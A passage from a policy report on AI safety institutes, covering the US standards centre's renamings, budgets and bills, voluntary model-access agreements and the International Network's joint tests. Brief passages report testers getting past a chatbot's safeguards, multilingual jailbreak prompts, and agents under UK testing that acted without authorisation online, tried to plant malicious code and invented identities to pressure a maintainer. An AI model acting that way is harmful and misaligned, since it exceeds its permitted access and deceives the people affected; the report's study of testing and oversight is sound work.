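Pay is another obstacle, because German law generally stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Bitkom wants a statute that would exempt the institute and eventually make access to classified information possible. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company wholly owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which can set higher salaries where it has compelling reasons and can carry 30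 per cent of its annual allocation across financial years. German proposals for the budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the British figure. In July the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form.

### Whether a lack of power helps

Many people involved in these institutes think it is an advantage that the institutes have no regulatory power. They argue that a developer may show an unreleased model to scientists who want to understand it, but will involve its lawyers if those scientists can issue fines.

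Pralle and colleagues describe a risk of housing an institute in Germany's Network Agency, the central national authority for enforcing the AI Act. If a developer voluntarily shared a troubling result with the institute, the agency might use it to ask the Commission to open proceedings against the developer. A cautious company would therefore share less. The paper suggests that the institute should pass only general findings to the two agencies and keep developer-specific information to itself.

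British experience offers some support for this. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its testers got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours and, as is their practice, shared the results so that OpenAI could fix the weaknesses. Companies have an interest in free expert testing that carries no risk of a penalty.

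But the institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia have no power over developers either, and none of them received Mythos, so weak powers alone cannot explain Britain's access. Money, skilled staff and close relations with the American companies are at least as likely to explain it.

Voluntary access is also easy to lose. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. UK AISI had resumed testing by October 2026. A British law requiring access might not have prevented the block, since an American company would have faced conflicting orders from two governments, but it would have given Britain a legal claim.

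Wählisch notes that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to the company's next model, while the company can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found. Such an institute could find it awkward to support a common standard that its main suppliers of models disliked.

The Commission has been in the Network from the beginning, and the other members joined despite the prospect of its enforcement powers. They may still be careful about what they tell it, because sharing a model's test results could lead to an investigation of the company that made it. Sharing a testing method carries no such risk, so the argument for weak powers is much stronger for joint testing than for writing common methods.

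Germany's government and the British MPs both favour keeping testers and enforcers apart. This protects the testers' access only if they can withhold what companies tell them, but then a serious finding may never reach the authority able to act on it. Wählisch asks which German authority could demand corrective action, and when the institute would have to involve it. One answer might be to require the institute to report a narrow set of grave dangers and keep everything else confidential. Companies would then know in advance which results could be reported.

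### Who could commit to a common text

No institute can conclude a treaty for its country, and even modest cooperation tends to involve politicians. When the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share findings and develop best practice together, ministers from the two governments signed the memorandum (DSIT, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). A Network text meant to commit governments would need at least ministerial approval.

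The Commission comes closest to being able to commit itself to a test method, because the department that sends experts to the Network also supervises developers. South Korea could commit itself through its science minister. In Britain, Canada and Australia, ministers could promise that their own institutes would use a common method, but would need new legislation to impose it on developers generally. The Japanese and Singaporean institutes could recommend a text to the ministries that fund or oversee them. France has its own seat, but under the AI Act only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a French signature would add expertise but little legal force. The same would apply to Germany.

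The Commission's position therefore matters more than the number of signatures, because the Commission is the member best able to enforce a common text. The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a test method the Commission required would apply to American developers too. But the Commission also has the least freedom to compromise over the text's wording. It could not accept a method that conflicted with the Act, and it would have to defend its choice in court if a developer objected.

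## The United States centre and its changes of name and purpose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most of the other leading developers are American, so common rules on testing need American support more than any other country's. The US member of the Network is a small centre in the Commerce Department that has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, an acronym it shared with the Canadian institute). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When the government added "standards" to the title, it also told the centre to resist foreign regulation, and the two are hard to reconcile.

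### From safety to standards

The original institute worked on standards before "standards" was added to its name. EA Crux Project, an online reference site, describes it as the federal government's hub for AI safety research, evaluation and standard-setting. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. This was close to expert standard-setting, because government specialists wrote the guidelines and companies applied them, but no law required the companies to do so.

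Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The department gave the centre six tasks:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems with other parts of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
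- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
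- represent American interests abroad.

The centre's task of representing American interests matters most to the Network. The centre must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It must also work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". This second aim shows that the United States intends to help write standards, but it may also make its partners suspicious of its motives.

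The centre's testing changed less than the language used to describe it. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre has tested frontier models continuously since the Biden years. In an opinion piece written the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) saw a continuing commitment to standards, with the emphasis moved from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick said the centre would hold AI to national security standards but promised that standards would not limit innovators.

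Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick describing the centre, at an awards event on the day of the announcement, as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports him saying that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, but that "we're not going to regulate it". On this account, the centre provides a service to companies that ask for it.

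In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff presented slides listing five focus areas, none of which contains the word "standards" (NIST, 2026). The areas were AI adoption across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

### Super intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the federal technology news site MeriTalk. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

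The centre's tasks hardly changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and keeps the passages on foreign regulation and American dominance. The new wording could slightly complicate international drafting, since the other members' laws and the existing ISO and IEC work all refer to artificial intelligence.

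### Why American agencies prefer private standards

NIST develops measurements and guidelines and has no power to regulate AI companies, so the centre has none either. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to the centre. Because Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law, Lutnick could change its mission by announcement, and a later commerce secretary could change it back the same way.

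American law also discourages agencies from writing their own technical standards. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government-written standard instead must explain its choice to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB Circular A-119, its guidance on applying the rule, defines a consensus body as one with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and decisions by consensus.

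The Network would have trouble meeting that description, because its members are all public authorities and companies cannot join. An American agency that wanted to cite a test method in a contract or regulation would therefore have to look first for one from ISO, IEC or a similar organisation. The centre could still submit a method agreed in the Network to a consensus body, much as NIST already does with its zero drafts, and federal agencies could use the result. This route fits NIST's stated support for "voluntary and market-driven" international standards better than a standard issued by governments would.

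The preference for consensus standards is older than the 1995 Act. OMB first issued its circular in the early 1980s, Congress later wrote the policy into law, and presidents of both parties have kept it. A future president could drop the language about dominance within days of taking office, but American officials would probably still want private bodies to issue the final standards.

### The centre in 2026

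The centre lost two directors in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was doing the job alongside his own.

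Meanwhile, the White House was giving national security officials a larger part in testing. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The lead departments consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST and has no other role in the process. The order does not mention the centre, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

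If the most important American tests are classified, the centre cannot show other members how they work. A common testing standard would then have to rely on whatever the United States was willing to release.

Within days of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. In May, officials had already made the centre remove an announcement of testing agreements with three companies. Some in the administration objected that the order created a new group to do what the centre was already doing. In August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

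The halt was only partial. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities close to those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. According to NIST, the centre has issued key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation under its latest name. Associated Press overstated the halt when it reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

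Still, an administration that wants American AI to win has an obvious reason to make an exception for a report on a Chinese competitor. Other countries also need published results on American models, because their companies and ministries mostly use those.

The centre also had little influence on the government's main decisions about frontier models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after the centre had tested the model in question. Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a contest among the president's advisers, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. The episode showed that the American government can restrict a model without a new AI law, but the officials with that power did not need the centre's findings or an agreed international test to use it.

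### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. Under the plan, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

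On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

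The optimists have a point about influence. The centre was in NIST throughout the dispute over Mythos and Fable, and its independence from the White House did little to get its views heard. UK AISI has continued to publish since moving to the Cabinet Office.

But the critics' worry is more serious for international standards. Foreign experts will accept an American test method more readily if they can see the results behind it and believe that nobody removed the unfavourable ones. The White House had told the centre to stop publishing before asking its staff to report there. A formal rule that the centre's scientists decide what to publish, with exceptions for classified material, would address much of this worry wherever the staff are based.

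The White House has also created a larger body for AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it in early October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the force's other leaders as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of them represents NIST.

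### Ten or fifteen million dollars

Reports of the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress provides $10 million a year, which is the figure the Associated Press uses. The centre also has a $10 million loan, which it is spreading over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer therefore puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

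This also explains why the two reports give different ratios of UK AISI's budget to the centre's. Associated Press says the centre has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as the centre. They roughly agree on UK AISI's budget, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. The budget gap will widen once the centre has spent the loan, unless Congress provides more.

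The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year, about what Britain spends, to do the AI readiness work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A centre with $10 million or $15 million can send experts to meetings and comment on drafts, but it will struggle to do the repeated testing that shows whether a proposed method works.

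### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed to give the centre a basis in law, increase its funding or move it elsewhere in government. Other bills would regulate frontier AI developers and could create demand for the centre's work.

| Bill | Main effect | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Writes the centre's role into law, raises its funding to $20 million and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | House Science Committee markup, June 2026 |
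| Great American AI Act | Authorises $100 million and moves the centre out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department | Discussion draft, never introduced in full |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets federal rules for frontier developers and limits state rules | Introduced; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties | Outline, 19 November 2026 |
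| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee since July 2026 |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would do most to protect the centre as it is. A president could no longer abolish the centre by order, and scientists might be more willing to join. Colleagues of the bill's sponsors wanted more money for it, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. The bill would largely confirm the centre's existing work, so it might not remove the instruction to resist foreign regulation.

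The Great American AI Act would have brought the centre closer to setting standards. Under the draft, the centre would license independent organisations to audit AI models, and frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. To license auditors, the centre would have had to decide what a competent audit includes. It would therefore have needed detailed test methods, and could have taken some from the Network.

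The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, went on to introduce the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

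The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties but no text yet. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for outside checks on developers and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention the centre.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new majority is keener on AI legislation, but Trump can veto it, and 56 senators are well short of the 67 needed to override him. A modest bill that funds the centre and writes its role into law seems more likely to be enacted than one that regulates developers.

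Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies and experience with national security work. A move to the Energy or Defense Department could improve the centre's testing but make it a worse partner for the Network if more of the results became secret.

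### What "standards" in the title is worth

The centre has a role in American work on standards. According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the AI Action Plan calls for NIST, including the centre, to work with industry so that incident-response standards cover AI. The centre is also well qualified for technical drafting. Transformer reports that the centre's staff are widely regarded as among the best technical specialists in Washington.

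But the administration expects American standards to spread mainly through American products. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a federal government website, predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards", and lists standards among America's exports to its allies. In September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to establish standards themselves and to work with independent auditors. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role that leaves for government testing.

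The centre can promote a common test method and still serve American interests, because American companies that sell in many countries would save time and money if every government accepted the same test. Limits on what a model may do, or duties that follow from a bad test result, look much more like the foreign regulation that the centre's instructions require it to oppose. The Network's move from safety to measurement in December 2025 suited the American position well.

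The two could still conflict over Europe. If the Commission wrote a Network test method into its rules for evaluating models, advice that the centre had helped to draft would become part of a system that can fine American companies. The centre might respond by keeping future texts vague or by insisting that nobody make them binding. Or it might reason that the Commission will test American models in any case, and that American companies are better off with methods their own government helped to write. Helping to write the methods would serve the goal of dominance better, but the centre would need enough staff, money and freedom to publish to win technical arguments.

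## Access to models by voluntary agreement

The American centre cannot win an argument about test methods unless it has tried them on the strongest models, which belong to a few companies. Every other institute in the Network has the same problem, and all except the European Commission's AI Office get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The terms of that agreement affect how much an institute learns and how much of what it learns others can use.

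### What an access agreement covers

If testers receive a model some weeks before release, the developer has time to fix the problems they find. But the developer may also keep changing the model, and then the results will not quite describe the version the public gets. Agreements therefore often give testers access after release as well.

Which version of a model testers receive matters as much as when they receive it. Refusals hide what a model can do, so testers want a version that refuses less. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Such a version would be useful to criminals, and any unreleased model is a trade secret, so an agreement also needs rules on security and confidentiality. The remaining terms cover what testers report to the developer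 and what they may disclose to others.

An accident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows why a developer might worry about security. Wählisch recounts that AI agents under test there acted without authorisation on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. UK AISI discovered and disclosed the incident itself, and set out to change its testing practices. Even so, any company negotiating its next agreement has good reason to ask for tighter controls.

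Outsiders know the terms of the American agreements mainly from NIST's announcements, which describe timing, safeguards and feedback in general language. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement explains who decides on publication, how long testers may keep a model, or how a company can leave its agreement.

### The American and British arrangements

The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they cover access to major new models before and after release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback on possible safety improvements. The centre planned to work closely with UK AISI on that feedback. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes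 as not legally binding.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so five companies now took part, not including Meta. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can join the testing and report through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes.

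By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements, including some of models that the developers had not yet released. That is respectable experience for a small office. But NIST did not list the models, so outsiders can learn little from the figure about which methods the centre used or how well they worked.

The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. On 11 May Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found that the link led to an error message, and later to the centre's own site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. NIST's site has the same text, and the centre continued testing. But when a press release is the only public account of an agreement, the government can make the terms harder to find by deleting a page.

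UK AISI works with the same companies. Alder's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's release in June 2024, and that UK AISI shared its results with the American institute under a partnership the two had signed that April. This is an encouraging precedent for the Network because one institute's access informed another's work.

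At least some of the British results have also reached the public. Transformer points out that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from the American centre. A model card is the document a developer publishes about a new model, so the companies chose which findings to include.

### The executive order of June 2026

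The White House order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to early access, controlled by national security agencies. A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply to the government's access. The developer can also help choose the partners and ask whether a model still under development counts as covered.

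A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines, but both the draft and the final order rule out compulsory licensing. A thorough international test method that takes ten weeks may be good science, but American testers could not finish it within the government's 30 days, so it would be of little use to them before release.

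Officials completed the framework by early August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies met White House officials to discuss the framework, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Presidential advisers told them that the government would not, for now, seek to test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

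On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of it, but argues that a document known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and invites regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Network's other members therefore also have no public text to align their tests with.

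Companies may be less free to refuse than the order suggests. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the arrangement "voluntary in form". 高 reports a stronger view from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Events in June support her view. The Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to take two models offline. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and officials approved some of those partners one by one.

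Pressure of this kind makes access more secure, since a company that stopped cooperating would risk something worse. It does much less to establish standards, because the White House can apply it to one company and not another, without any published test for when it will do so. Five Democratic senators complained about this in the summer and asked what criteria the administration used to assess models.

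### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to check themselves. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

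None of these layers requires a company to show a model to a government institute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and write their own standards and best practices. They could end up competing with the Network, or they could become the main users of its test methods, since auditors at six companies will need such methods and the institutes already have some.

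The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has, however, agreed to government testing. Meta signed the accord but was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. Voluntary commitments tend to produce such gaps because each company chooses the ones that suit it.

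Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### Proposals for compulsory review

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before first releasing them and before releasing substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

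The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. A developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would protect companies from indefinite delay and give the government a strong reason to hire enough testers.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | When | Can the developer refuse? |
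|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the US centre | The centre, with other agencies | Before and after release | Yes |
| June 2026 order | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes, on paper |
| September 2026 accord | Auditor or evaluator that works with the company | No fixed period | Yes |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 to 60 days before release | No |

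*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also make review compulsory but would give the work to independent verification organisations. Gottheimer thinks such organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The FRONTIER Act's approach looks more promising for the Network, because private verifiers would need to publish their methods so that clients and the public could compare their work, whereas the NSA could keep its methods secret.

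Some of the companies themselves want binding rules. According to 高, Anthropic favours mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants a single national standard set by Congress. Google has proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

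### How dependence on companies limits authority

Suppose an institute tests a model and finds that it gives real help with a cyberattack. The company can refuse to supply its next model, and the institute's staff know this when they write their report. They may describe the result more gently or share it only with the company. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, so even an honest report loses some credibility.

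Before a foreign regulator adopts a test method, it will want to see how the method performed on several strong models and where it failed. If the institute that tested the method cannot publish those results, the regulator has to take the method on trust, and a rival expert cannot show that it is wrong. The Network colleagues who write the standard may also lack the evidence, because an institute that promised confidentiality to a company may be unable to show them the results.

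Voluntary agreements cause the most difficulty when a standard requires developers to submit their models for testing. A company that has agreed to testing can withdraw, and is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result, while a company that never signed has no obligation to take part. Only a law, or a customer with enough buying power, can make the requirement binding.

Wählisch emphasizes what happens after the test. An institute that finds a dangerous capability cannot make the company act on it, and a company that mentions the test publicly does not have to say how it responded or whether the testers thought the response was adequate. He warns that without a formal process for acting on evaluations, an institute could do impressive research that changes nothing. He recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

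The evidence for these claims is uneven. Fear of losing access is a plausible motive, but the clearest interruptions so far came from the American government, which halted much of the centre's publication and for a time kept foreign institutes away from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with UK AISI after it found flaws in their products. The concern about unpublished results is much better supported, and compulsory access would not resolve it. Under Gottheimer's bill, for example, the NSA would have access to every covered model, but a standards committee in Geneva might still learn nothing from this.

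### What consent can still support

Defenders of voluntary access can argue that it allows closer technical cooperation than an inspector might get. A developer that wants help will provide a model without its safeguards and let its engineers explain odd results. NIST credits its agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", and UK AISI's findings gave companies the chance to fix weaknesses before release. But NIST is describing its own programme, and outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements were without published details.

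A body can write a standard without any power to inspect, as the IAEA did for ordinary nuclear power plants. Its drafters needed experience, which they got from regulators and industry. The institutes are gaining the same kind of experience. Developers' consent is enough for a standard that only covers how evaluators run a test, but not for one that requires developers to accept a test.

An institute could reduce secrecy by insisting on publishing its method and a summary of results within, say, three months of a model's release, and letting the company remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If all the Network's members asked for the same clause, a company could not favour the institute with the weakest terms. It could still refuse them all, but it would have to explain its objection to several governments.

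An institute can download an open-weight model, test it and publish everything without anyone's permission, as the American centre showed with China's GLM-5.2. The Network could develop a test method publicly on such models, then use its private access to check that the method also works on stronger ones. This approach is limited because the most dangerous abilities may appear first in closed models, and a developer's monitoring and account controls are not part of the weights. But anyone could repeat the tests on open-weight models, including developers and governments that have no access agreements.

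## What the joint testing exercises showed

Members of the Network have used open-weight models for most of their joint tests, since every institute can download them. They have published three exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test across languages in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later exercise by October 2026.

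The institutes were more interested in how to test together than in how the models scored. This is the right emphasis for standards, since laboratories that follow a common method should get about the same results. The table shows which institutes ran a model themselves. The others translated prompts, marked responses or gave advice.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Institutes that ran a model |
|---|---|---|---|
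| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the language strand | Harmful requests in ten languages; separate cybersecurity strand | Singapore, Japan, Australia; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Agents, July 2025: leakage and fraud | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
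| Agents, July 2025: cybersecurity | Two open models, both unnamed | Two hacking benchmarks | United Kingdom, European Union, Australia |

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in October and November 2024. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded every choice about prompts and settings. They also used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, to see whether the tools would work together. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results.

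One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American institute got 96.4 per cent and the British one 94.8, but Singapore's got only 89.9.

The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to two technical choices. One was the token limit, which caps the length of the model's response and, if set too low, cuts it off before the answer. The other was the parser, the software that picks the final answer out of the text. If it is built for a different format, it marks a correct answer wrong. After the institutes aligned these choices, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent with the same model and questions.

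The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than the reported margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) can explain. The remaining gap may exist because the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples and the British team apparently did not.

The teams needed the logs because the scores alone would not have shown what had gone wrong. According to UK AISI, members have since agreed, among other things, that transcripts should be checked.

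The institutes also got different results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, so a model can fail by inventing an answer. Here they varied the prompts on purpose. They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains. The model scored 73.3 when the British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and 77.5 when Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples. It scored 82.7 when the American team spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had it reason step by step.

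Debugging could not close this gap, because the institutes were measuring different things. The American figure is closer to the best the model can do, and the British figure is closer to what an ordinary user might get. A standard has to specify which of these to measure. The institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across several prompting strategies, which represents the results more faithfully than a single number but is harder for a ministry to use.

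Only the American institute ran the model on the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages, so its results could not be compared with another institute's. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had given it examples of worked reasoning in English for every language, and members discussed whether examples in each language would be fairer.

### Ten languages and two kinds of marker

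Singapore and Japan led the February 2025 exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. The full set had 699 prompts, drawn from three existing datasets. Many were requests for help with violent crime, financial crime or breaches of privacy and copyright, and 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in all, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

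Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on its own platform. A third model marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable. Annotators at the participating institutes then marked the same responses by hand, following a guide that Singapore had written. The annotators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and the other's 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model.

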